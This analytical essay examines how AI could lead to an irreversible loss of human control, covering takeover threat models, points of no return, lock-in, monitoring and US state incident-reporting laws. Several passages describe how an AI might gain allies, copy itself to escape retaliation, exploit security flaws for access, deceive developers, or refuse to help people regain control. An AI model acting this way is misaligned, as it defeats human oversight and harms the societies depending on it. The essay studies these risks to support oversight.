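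Christiano made a related objection in the 2014 reading group. He argued that war requires large investments in people and equipment, so a company that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to conquer anyone. But he made an exception for a fast and unexpected change in what is valuable. If AI research suddenly became the most important activity in the world, a company's share of the world's resources might rise from 0.01% to 90%.

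The holder of the lead might not need to build an army if it could use other people's. Members of the reading group compared an AI takeover to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each began with a few hundred men, but they also had local allies, and the diseases they brought killed huge numbers of people. One participant took this as a sign that Spanish technology had not been decisive. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that AI could also find allies, for instance by advising one side in a world war and ending up in charge when the war ended.

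Hacking and persuasion need even less equipment, so an AI system could probably use them first. Either could do enormous damage, but that would be far from enough to give the system control of a country. A government whose computers had failed could still order soldiers to cut the power to a data centre, if it knew which one to target and the soldiers' own equipment still worked.

Nuclear weapons make it even harder for the holder of an AI lead to override states. Nine countries have them, and some keep part of their arsenal on submarines that are very hard to find. To dominate these countries, the holder would have to stop almost every retaliatory missile. If a defence system had a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 missiles, it would have only a 37% chance of stopping them all. At 99.9% per missile, that chance would rise to about 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance of losing at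 least one city.

AI might weaken nuclear deterrence by tracking submarines or disabling the systems that send launch orders. Attempting this would be very dangerous, because a government that expected to lose its arsenal might use it first. Deterrence also works only on an attacker with something to lose. A president would normally fear losing cities. A misaligned AI system might care about losing its data centres and power stations, but it could copy itself to many places, and there would be no clear target for retaliation if the attacker were hidden.

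The closest historical test of the fourth premise is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use it to take over the world, and the reading group disagreed about whether it could have. One member thought a few bombs followed quickly by more might have given the US world domination. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing vast territory and much of its industry to Germany. Grace added that even if the US had come to dominate the world, any small group within the country would have found it hard to do the same.

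The US also had good reasons for restraint that might not apply to AI. Another participant suggested that the government would have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of world dominance and a 50% chance of destruction, while an AI system with a vast and unusual goal might accept it. American leaders also needed the support of soldiers, voters and Congress. Leaders with obedient machines would need much less of that support, so US restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence of how they would act.

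### Would governments step in?

Governments have obvious ways to stop a company from overpowering them. They can inspect it, regulate it, cut off its electricity or arrest its executives. One reader of Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company becoming more powerful than the state. This is also the main reason for Torges's low estimate for company leaders.

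But nationalisation would move the lead from a company to a head of government, whom Torges considers the greater danger. The objection is therefore good evidence against rule by a chief executive, but not against rule by a president. The outcome would depend on whether courts and legislators shared control of the AI with the president's office.

A government also has to notice the danger and decide to act. At its first meeting, in October 2026, the US government's Super Intelligence Force ordered a report on AI risks, including the risk of losing control of models, and asked an official to set up a way of reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). These steps are sensible, but they come early in a process that can take years.

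The White House had chosen a much lighter approach two weeks earlier. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment that left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. OpenAI had just confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Department of Commerce and the financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The US government had the power to demand more from the companies that week but chose not to.

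Without a large jump in capability, all of these obstacles could hold. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes a scenario in which bottlenecks slow AI down, competitors quickly catch up, real-world effects take time and governments cope. Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this scenario, since the leading companies are still close together. A sudden jump could change that. In 2014, Christiano thought the world was completely unprepared for a conflict with advanced AI. He said he would be surprised if that were still true once human-level AI looked plausible, but he thought the danger depended on whether capabilities might jump quickly and unexpectedly.

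### The cryptography findings of 2026

In late 2026, AI gave two private companies knowledge that could have been dangerous if misused. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026).

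On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. They said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The same day, the National Security Agency urged the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and was designed to resist quantum computers. British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster switch, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

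This was far from a decisive strategic advantage. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards and are no immediate threat to the public. But a less scrupulous company could have kept a similar discovery secret and tried to use it to read other people's messages. The public learned of the weaknesses because the companies chose to report them and the government chose to issue a warning. The companies have not said exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long only a few people knew about them.

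The case is also relevant to the first premise, because two companies found weaknesses independently while testing their models, so neither could have counted on being the only one to know. We should expect this if the leading companies are only months apart. The independent discoveries also explain the urgency, since a foreign laboratory or a criminal group might find the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that others besides American laboratories are doing this research, and they have restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

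Institutions responded quickly, partly because they had a remedy ready. The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for post-quantum encryption methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. Those standards were designed for a different threat, but they also protect against the new weaknesses. The NSA already had a plan for the switch, with a deadline of 1 January, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. If AI had found a weakness that nobody had spent years preparing for, officials might have been able to warn people but not offer a solution. Otto concludes that organisations should be able to replace any encryption method quickly instead of trusting one to last.

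Replacing the old cryptography will take time, even with a solution available. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now, but have moved their target to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Most organisations have less expertise and less warning. Finishing in a few months would be remarkably fast, but AI capability would grow 64-fold in six months if it doubled every month.

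Some of the damage may already be irreversible. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warnings that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. New encryption can protect future messages, but not copies already collected.

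## What makes a loss of human control irreversible

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters in losing control to AI is the point of no return, when people lose the ability to change the outcome. It may come years before any AI holds power. Similarly, when an adversary copies a secret message, the sender loses the chance to protect it, even though the copy may do no harm until the adversary decodes it years later.

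Kokotajlo was writing for people planning careers in AI safety. Someone who expects an AI takeover in 20 years might think it sensible to spend 10 of them training. But if the point of no return is eight years away, the training will end two years too late. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says we should focus on "the time when you can do something about it" instead of the time when the disaster happens.

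The post gives three examples of how it could be too late before any AI has taken over. In one, a company contains a superhuman AI but doesn't know how to align it, and its rivals are about to build and release their own. If nobody had time to convince the rivals of the danger, people would already have lost, even if the rivals' AI took years to conquer the world.

Fairly weak AI systems might also spread through the economy and improve much faster than the methods for controlling them. By the time the danger was obvious, so many people would be making money from AI that no government could slow it down or keep it out of positions of power. People would wish they had built a political movement earlier, when it would have met less opposition.

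Kokotajlo's last example requires AI to be very good only at persuasion. Rich ideological groups would have the best persuasion tools, and politics would become so tribal that nobody could get governments or AI companies to take the risks seriously.

The economic example most closely resembles 2026, when AI companies' revenue was growing several-fold a year. But most Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast, so opposition to slowing down would have to come mainly from investors and officials. The persuasion example is harder to believe. Many countries already have tribal politics and still pass laws on AI, so the tools would have to work far better than today's propaganda.

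### Too late for whom?

A commenter on the post objected that nobody can say when it is too late without saying what people could still do. A dropped ball, for example, speeds up by 9.8 metres per second every second. A net that can stop the ball at up to 9.8 metres per second must catch it within the first second, while a net that can stop it at twice that speed can catch it up to a second later. The point of no return depends on the net, so it would be a mistake to work out that point first and then use it to choose how strong the net should be.

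The same commenter doubted that anyone could date a loss of "influence", because influence depends on too many things. Humanity arguably lost some influence over AI when OpenAI launched, some when Wiener didn't devote himself to alignment in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Historians could date an AI takeover, but they couldn't give a single date when it became too late to stop it.

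Kokotajlo agreed that the point of no return depends on who is trying to act, and said the post had always referred to a particular "we". He measures the loss against the influence this group has now, so the Greeks are not relevant. The group passes the point of no return when it loses most of that influence.

Even with the reply, the date is hard to find, because somebody still has to decide how little influence is too little. But Kokotajlo's practical advice doesn't depend on an exact date, only on the weaker claim that people's options shrink well before a takeover, which the commenter accepted.

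Whether a point of no return has passed depends on who is trying to regain control and what they can do. A Kingsland resident who disliked the data-centre ordinance could not rescind it, but the council could, and did. Ordinary citizens might lose all influence over an AI system while the company that built it could still switch it off. In the discussion of *AI timelines and points of no return*, one participant thinks it is too late only once the most powerful people have no way to discover that an AI system is misaligned, or no way to respond if they do.

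A useful definition of a point of no return counts only the actions that people know about and have a realistic chance of carrying out. If it counted everything physically possible, people would never pass that point, because somebody could always type the code for a friendly superintelligence by chance.

### Three grades of irreversibility

People often call a change irreversible when it is only very expensive to undo. Suppose a country has let AI run its power grid, hospitals and payments, and now wants to take them back. It could be in any of three positions:

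- *Reversal is costly.* The country still has enough engineers and spare equipment to replace the AI. It might suffer blackouts and lose a tenth of its income for two years.
- *Reversal needs the AI's cooperation.* Nobody else understands the systems well enough to run them, so people can take over only if the AI teaches them how or keeps things working in the meantime.
- *Reversal is impossible.* No action open to people would succeed, with or without help.

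Apollo's persistence axis measures how hard it is to stop a harm, but it doesn't account for whose help people would need, which can matter more than the difficulty. A country that needs the AI's cooperation is not much worse off than one that can manage alone if the AI faithfully follows instructions, but it cannot reverse the harm if the AI is misaligned and refuses to help. The country might not know whether the AI would help until it asked.

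An AI system that would help people take back control of the grid this year might refuse after its next round of training, or because its owner ordered it to. A software update could therefore leave a country that depends on the system's cooperation permanently unable to regain control.

### A model of a tipping point

A simple model, invented here for illustration, shows how a society might cross a threshold without noticing. Let *h* be the share of real decisions in human hands, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Suppose it changes at the rate

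d*h*/d*t* = *h*(1 − *h*)(*h* − *a*)

where *a* is a tipping value. When *h* is above *a*, the right-hand side is positive and human influence recovers. When *h* is below *a*, human influence falls towards zero.

People can use the decisions they still make to win back others. For example, a parliament that understands the AI it relies on can pass a law that returns some decisions to officials, while one that understands very little of it may ask the AI to draft the law. The tipping value, *a*, is the amount of control people need to keep in order to regain the rest, so it rises when AI becomes harder to do without.

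Suppose people make 70% of real decisions and *a* is 0.3. Then AI improves, or a rival country automates its army, and *a* jumps to 0.75. If we measure time in years, human influence develops as follows:

| | Now | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* stays at 0.3 | 70% | 78% | 98% | almost 100% |
| *a* rises to 0.75 | 70% | 69% | 60% | 25% |

When *a* rises, the threshold moves past people even though they have changed nothing, and their influence starts to fall instead of growing. After a year they still make 69% of decisions. An inspector who visited every ministry would find almost the same people deciding almost the same things. Nobody has voted to give up power or adopted a new system.

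Even so, they haven't yet passed a point of no return. How long they have depends on how far they can lower *a*. If they can bring it back down to 0.3, they have about nine and a half years to do it before *h* falls below that level too. If they can only lower it to 0.6, they have a little less than five years. If they can't lower *a* at all, they have to take decisions back directly. At first they would need to regain just over 5 percentage points, but after five years they would need more than 15, and after ten years more than 50.

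The model leaves out a great deal. It counts decisions about school lunches and nuclear weapons as parts of the same total. It also implies that people above the tipping value eventually regain every decision, although few of them would want to. Nobody has measured *a*, and there may be no single value to measure. Still, the model is useful for showing that the present level of human influence can be a poor guide to its future level.

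The loss would be permanent only if *a* stayed above *h*. Whatever raised *a* would have to last, and people would have to have no other way of lowering it. Knowledge of how to build AI will probably last, since people rarely forget widely used technologies. But *a* also depends on skills, infrastructure, competition and enforcement, which can all change.

### Skills, infrastructure and competition

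People who stop doing a job gradually forget how to do it. This is Bainbridge's "irony of automation", and it applies to whole societies too. Once the last engineers who have run a power grid by hand retire, the country can't simply decide to run it by hand again.

People can relearn lost skills. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to make it unnecessary. It brought the training back in 2015, partly because of fears that an enemy could disable the satellites. This was fairly easy because other people still knew how to do it and the books still existed. Training replacements for an entire generation of surgeons or judges would take much longer, and after a rapid jump in capability, people might have written nothing about how the newest systems worked. Lost skills would therefore make a reversal slow and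 expensive but probably not impossible, unless people needed their skills back at once.

Dependence on infrastructure run by AI could prevent a reversal even if people knew what to do. *AI timelines and points of no return* calls this a "soft" point of no return, when people could in theory still turn AI off but lack the political will. At a "hard" point of no return, the AI can stop them from doing so. The post argues that the soft point is likely to come first and is about as hard to recover from as the hard one.

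One participant in the discussion thought people had already passed the soft point. Another mentioned that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many users missed the old model that the company brought it back for paying customers. That dependence was mild, since OpenAI could have kept to its decision and accepted some angry customers. Switching off the AI that ran a country's hospitals would be much harder.

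A third participant made a better objection: political will goes up and down. Governments that lack the will to act this year might find it next year, so it is odd to call its absence a point of no return. China's leader, for example, might order a secret study of how to stop superintelligence and then put the whole country behind the plan. The post's author replied that a society could become so "captive" that no independent will to govern remained. This reply shifts the argument from what people want to why they can't change their minds, and explaining that requires some further cause, such as AI that shapes public opinion.

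A society can depend on a technology and still control it. Modern societies would collapse without electricity, yet people can decide how to generate it and replace one power station at a time. They would have the same freedom with AI if they could replace each system while the others kept running. That would no longer be possible if the systems depended on one another so closely that nobody could remove one safely, or if they worked together to prevent their replacement.

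Competition could stop people from taking back control from AI even if they had the skills and the will. A country that took its army out of AI control might be defenceless against one that didn't, so each country might leave AI in control even though all would prefer not to.

Countries could agree to give up AI together, as they have sometimes done with other technologies. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although any one country could have saved money by continuing to use them. The agreement worked partly because industry developed substitutes. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which inspectors had no right to visit. Countries would have more reason to cheat on an agreement to give up AI, because AI would be much more useful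 to them than refrigerants were.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, suggests that two countries could agree to build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty. Each would need to verify that the other had done so, which would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work than researchers have now. If this worked, the treaty could free both countries from a race that neither wanted, but they might never be able to change its rules.

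### How machines could preserve a regime

A state of affairs that keeps itself in place in this way is an example of lock-in. Forethought discusses the definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards. This definition covers a dictator who could change the law but never will, and a society that keeps changing within narrow limits, such as one that goes through endless booms and busts. But it draws no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary long-lasting effects, so lock-in is as hard to date as the point of no return.

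In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord sorts permanent dystopias by who wants them. Competition could produce one that nobody wants but nobody can leave. A small group could force one on everyone else. People could also settle into one willingly because they were mistaken about what was good. Machines could help preserve all three kinds.

To show how enforcement might work, Forethought imagines a single dominant power that wants to keep a constitution in force for ever. It would take four steps:

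1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it, for example by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to let the AGI settle disputes.
3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy it.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goals.

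Forethought compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But even the people who write a constitution may disagree about what it means, or change their minds. Madison and Hamilton disagreed in 1791 about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank, and in 1816, as president, Madison signed a law creating one. A stored AGI wouldn't change its mind in the same way, but it would have to apply its original goals to situations its designers had never imagined, and it might reach decisions that would have horrified them even if it kept those goals perfectly.

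Past regimes have also seemed permanent and then collapsed. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, where thousands of armed police and soldiers were waiting. Nobody gave the order to shoot, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open. A regime with automated police would be much better protected against this kind of collapse.

A regime with an automated police force would be less well protected against its own faults, because identical copies tend to share the same weaknesses. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A similar fault in an automated police force could give people a chance to overthrow the regime, though they would have to notice it and organise before the machines recovered. Leaders can also change course themselves. Mikhail Gorbachev had complete command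 of the Soviet police when he began loosening the state's control in the 1980s, and obedient machines would also have followed his orders.

### Rulers who don't die

Death has limited how long any ruler can keep a system in place. Francisco Franco, who ruled Spain for more than 35 years, said in 1969 that he had left everything "tied up, and well tied up" by choosing Juan Carlos as his successor. Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos supported a return to democracy, and by the end of 1978 Spain had a democratic constitution.

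Forethought argues that AI could remove this limit. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind or train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the leadership, the police and the army with copies of himself. Later rulers might not need to frighten or watch their citizens if they could ensure that nobody would rebel, by designing digital citizens to support the regime and perhaps by choosing the preferences of human children too.

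People could even do this to themselves. A believer might choose to become unable to doubt, or a party loyalist might choose never to want another party. Many people who weren't fanatics might do the same if their friends expected it as proof of commitment.

Copies of Stalin might not make a stable government, however. Stalin wanted to rule as well as to create a certain kind of society, so each copy would want to be in charge. The copies would also have reason to fear each other, since they would all know that Stalin had his rivals killed. An AI that cared only about enforcing a constitution would avoid this problem, because its copies would all want the same thing.

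These schemes also require their designers to give an AI exactly the goals they choose, which MIRI thinks nobody can do with today's methods. As long as that remains true, a dictator who tried to preserve his values in an AI would probably preserve different ones. That might not help the people living under it, because an AI would have as much reason to protect accidental goals as deliberate ones.

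The broadest objection is that societies always change. Even empires, religions and constitutions that seemed eternal have disappeared or changed beyond recognition. Forethought replies that past change doesn't rule out a permanent outcome, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. Change has continued because rulers die, children don't fully share their parents' values, new inventions disrupt old arrangements, and foreign powers interfere. A ruler with advanced AI could remove several of these causes, and there might eventually be no new technology left to discover.

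For this reply to support permanence, the regime's risk of falling must decline over time, because even a low risk will eventually end the regime if it stays constant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regime has a 1% chance of falling each year. If that risk stays the same, the regime will more likely than not be gone within 70 years, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about one in 23,000. But if the regime uses its time in power to halve the yearly risk every 50 years, it has about a 37% chance of never falling.

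MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses "lock-in escape velocity" to describe how short periods of entrenchment can turn into longer ones. A government that was secure for only ten years could use that time to develop the tools to stay for 50. The time to prevent this would be the first ten years, even though the regime would not yet be permanent. A rapid jump in AI capability would make such entrenchment easier, because the tools might all arrive within a few years.

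No one has shown that a regime could keep lowering its risk like this. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could lead to societies that remain stable for billions of years, describes his main discussion of the idea as "pretty hand-wavy". The economist Robin Hanson points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in about a billion years, so no regime would be strictly permanent. That limit matters for estimating the value of the whole future, but it would hardly matter to people living under the regime, for whom 200 years would be as bad as a billion.

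### What it is worth to wait

If people might never be able to undo a decision, they have a reason to delay it that ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in 1974, using the example of a government deciding whether to develop a piece of wild land. If it builds now, it can't restore the wilderness later. If it waits, it may learn how much the wilderness is worth and can still build. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument with two periods. The value of building now is

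*V*(build) = *B*₁(build) + E[*B*₂(build)]

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits in each period and E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The value of waiting is

*V*(wait) = *B*₁(wait) + E[max{*B*₂(build), *B*₂(wait)}]

The "max" is there because a government that has waited can learn the facts and then choose whichever option is better. A government that ignored this would pick the option with the better average and expect to get only the larger of E[*B*₂(build)] and E[*B*₂(wait)]. The option value of waiting is the difference between the expected benefits of these two approaches. It is never negative and doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, left it out.

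The same calculation applies to a country that could permanently hand its power grid to AI. Suppose an immediate handover would bring a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, the AI is equally likely to turn out trustworthy, with a benefit of 100, or untrustworthy, with a loss of 60.

| | If trustworthy | If untrustworthy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | 110 | −50 | 30 |
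| Wait, learn, then choose | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then hand over | 100 | −60 | 20 |

Waiting is worth 50 with learning and 20 without it, so the option value is 30. An analyst who forgot about learning would recommend handing over the grid immediately, because that is worth 30 and waiting would appear to be worth only 20.

This argument for caution holds only under certain conditions. One condition is that delay must not forfeit too much benefit. If handing over the grid now would bring a benefit of more than 30 in the first period, the country should do it now. The benefits lost by waiting can also be impossible to recover. The death of a patient while a hospital waits to adopt a better AI doctor is as permanent as a country's loss from trusting the wrong system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, similarly notes that the costs of an environmental policy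 can be irreversible, for instance when the policy requires equipment that has no other use.

For the option to postpone to have value, the decision-maker must also expect to learn something by waiting, as Fisher says. If an untrustworthy AI would behave perfectly in every test until it controlled the grid, waiting would teach the country nothing. Even so, if the chance that the AI was trustworthy were only one in four, the country would do best never to hand over the grid.

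Finally, waiting helps only if the country can still choose later. Competition might force it to hand over the grid in the second period, whatever it has learned. With these numbers, waiting is still better as long as the chance of that is below two-thirds. Above that, the country might as well take the early benefit. The tipping model suggests a further danger. While the country waits, *a* could rise past the tipping point unnoticed, and the country would lose its ability to choose while the choice still appeared open.

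### Is inevitability a political idea?

Beliefs about a point of no return can affect whether people reach it. In Noema's *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that technology companies have manufactured the belief that superintelligence is inevitable. He says that when executives claim progress can't be stopped, they mean that nobody can stop them. In his account, the belief attracts investors and researchers to the companies and discourages governments from regulating them in case a foreign rival builds it first. Other kinds of AI get less money, so the future comes to match the prediction.

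In the tipping model, a belief like this would raise *a*, because people who think they have already lost won't use the influence they still have. The "silent consensus" that Dean Ball described in the AI industry may be an example.

Part of O'Sullivan's case is weaker now than when he wrote it. He notes that researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-20th century, and treats the constantly moving date as a way to attract money and avoid accountability. AI has advanced so much since then that the latest forecasts deserve more respect than earlier ones. But the political argument doesn't depend on slow progress. *On Inevitability* (2026), a personal essay from August, accepts that AI is gaining abilities much faster than people are and still argues that superintelligence is not inevitable.

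A belief can serve somebody's interests and still be true. AI companies benefit when people think AI is unstoppable, which is a reason to examine the claim carefully, but it doesn't settle whether countries could agree to stop. That depends on things like who owns the chips, whether inspectors could detect cheating, and how much each government would lose by holding back.

O'Sullivan's criticism applies less easily to Kokotajlo, who wants people to act before the loss of control becomes irreversible. But O'Sullivan also worries about such warnings, because public debate can seem like a luxury when extinction is at stake. He would prefer citizens' assemblies with real authority over uses of AI such as facial recognition, public or cooperative ownership of important computing resources, and a say for workers in how algorithms manage them. These measures would keep more decisions in human hands,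 but they take time, and people who believe the deadline is close may not want to wait. If a government put all advanced AI under the control of a dozen officials to prevent an irreversible loss of control, everyone else might permanently lose control to those officials.

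## How the threshold might be noticed and kept at a distance

In the tipping model, people who still made 69% of decisions were already losing control, so anyone monitoring them would have needed to know how that share was changing as well as how large it was. In practice, monitors would first have to decide what to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, how much money AI spends unsupervised, and the share of widely consumed culture that AI creates.

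### What people could measure

Statistical offices divide national income mainly into pay and profits, and they count whatever an AI system earns for its owner as profit. Kulveit and colleagues want a separate category for AI. To measure it, somebody would have to decide, for example, how much of a bank's profit came from its AI and how much from its branches, brand and loans. Furman's estimate of what data centres have added to US GDP doesn't help, because it leaves out any work that AI does.

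AI's share of GDP could also stay low even as AI did more of the work. Suppose translators earn $100 million a year and AI replaces them all for $1 million. If competition passes the saving on to customers, AI does all the translating but adds only $1 million to GDP. A high share could be misleading too, because citizens in the leisure society would still own the machines and could switch them off.

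Corporate decisions are harder to count, because a company's records usually show who approved a decision, not who worked it out. Counting by approval would wrongly attribute Kingsland's data-centre ordinance to its council. Surveys of AI use don't distinguish a manager who asks a chatbot to fix a typo from one who asks it which factory to close. Closer study takes a lot of effort. METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and it examined the speed of research at that one company, not who made the decisions.

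How often people overrule an AI isn't a good measure of how independently they judge its proposals. Suppose 10% of an AI system's proposals are bad. One ministry rejects 30% of proposals at random, while another rejects 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. The first ministry overrules the AI in 30% of cases and the second in only 13.5%, so the first looks more independent. But the first lets through 70% of the bad proposals and the second lets through 10%. A ministry could test how well it catches bad proposals by adding a few deliberately bad ones to those it reviews. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

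The revenue that AI companies report measures what people spend on AI, so it is no guide to how much AI spends unsupervised. Banks could add up payments by AI agents if the agents identified themselves, but the total would depend on what counted as supervision. Trading programs have bought and sold shares for decades without anyone approving each trade, so counting those trades could make the total enormous even if nothing had changed. If approval counted as supervision, a company could cut its own total to zero by paying someone to approve every payment without reviewing it.

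Some companies partly measure AI's share of culture. The music streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated, but that they accounted for only about 0.5% of listening. Counting tracks would therefore have greatly exaggerated AI's audience. A count can also understate AI's influence, because it would find no AI content on a radio station where AI chose every song but all the musicians were human.

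Kulveit and colleagues also propose political indicators, such as the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law. But tax codes were hard to understand long before AI, and a chatbot can write a short, clear law that no legislator has thought about.

Even with perfect figures, nobody would know which values should cause alarm. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question the point at which human influence becomes critically compromised. All these figures also measure how much people use AI now, whereas the permanence claim is about whether they could stop. Drills would test this more directly. If a hospital ran one ward without AI for a day, it would find out which skills its staff had lost, and it could still retrain them.

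### When only a trigger is missing

Inspectors could also look at what AI systems have access to, which is easier to establish than who really made a decision. Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for when an AI system has the abilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could get them by itself, and only a trigger is missing. They compare this to a bomb that has its wires and explosives but has not been set off.

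People might create a state of vulnerability by putting AI in charge of something critical because they misjudge the risk or fear falling behind. An AI system might also create one by exploiting a security flaw to get access nobody meant to give it.

The trigger in this account is a malfunction, which could be misalignment or an ordinary fault like one users found in early GPT models. When they asked about a rare string of characters, a model explained the word "distribute" instead. Stix and colleagues think it would be extraordinarily difficult to prove in advance that a system will never have such a fault, so a state of vulnerability would be dangerous even if researchers had solved alignment.

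People can still get out of a state of vulnerability, which is the main difference from a point of no return. If a power company discovers that its AI can open every circuit breaker in the country, it can remove that permission the same afternoon, as long as the grid can run without it. After a point of no return, nothing people could do would be enough, even if no AI controlled anything yet, as in Kokotajlo's example of the contained AI.

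Stix and colleagues think a society in a state of vulnerability will very probably face a loss of control sooner or later, because every deployment is "a roll of the dice". That is right if the risk per year stays the same, but better safeguards could lower it. If the chance of a triggering event started at 2% a year and halved every ten years, there would be about a two-thirds chance that none ever happened. A dictatorship could last forever for the same reason, if its yearly chance of ending fell fast enough.

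Stix and colleagues would prefer society to avoid this state by giving each AI system only the permissions it needs and keeping the riskiest systems out of critical settings. If that fails, they recommend testing, monitoring and emergency plans to keep the loss of control "suspended" indefinitely. These measures would do little against a loss of control that happens without any malfunction, such as when officials hand over decisions to systems that work perfectly, or a president rules through obedient ones.

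### What companies have to report

American state laws on advanced AI mostly deal with incidents after they happen. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that these incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

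New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, a report must give the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Large developers there must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could be important in a software intelligence explosion, because a company could automate its research with a model it never released.

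From 2028, Illinois will also require annual independent audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit covers compliance with the law and the company's internal controls. A company might therefore pass by faithfully following a weak safety plan. A year is also a long interval. If AI capability doubled every three months, it would grow 16-fold between audits.

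These laws are better suited to sudden losses of control than to gradual ones. If a ministry comes to rely on AI instead of its own judgement over ten years, there is no specific date to report. The AI's developer has the duty to report, but might not know about the dependence because it builds up inside the ministry. A loss of control that kills or injures nobody can also fall outside these laws. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so California's wording on loss of control wouldn't cover it, although the wording on deception might.

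California's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out harm spread across many smaller incidents. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A thousand incidents that each cost $10 million would do $10 billion of damage, but none would reach that threshold.

Outsiders will have trouble spotting such a pattern. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests. The governor and legislators can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed, and the state will begin publishing a summary in 2027.

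### A speed limit on AI improving AI

None of these laws limits how quickly a company may improve its AI. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing down together.

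In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

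Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

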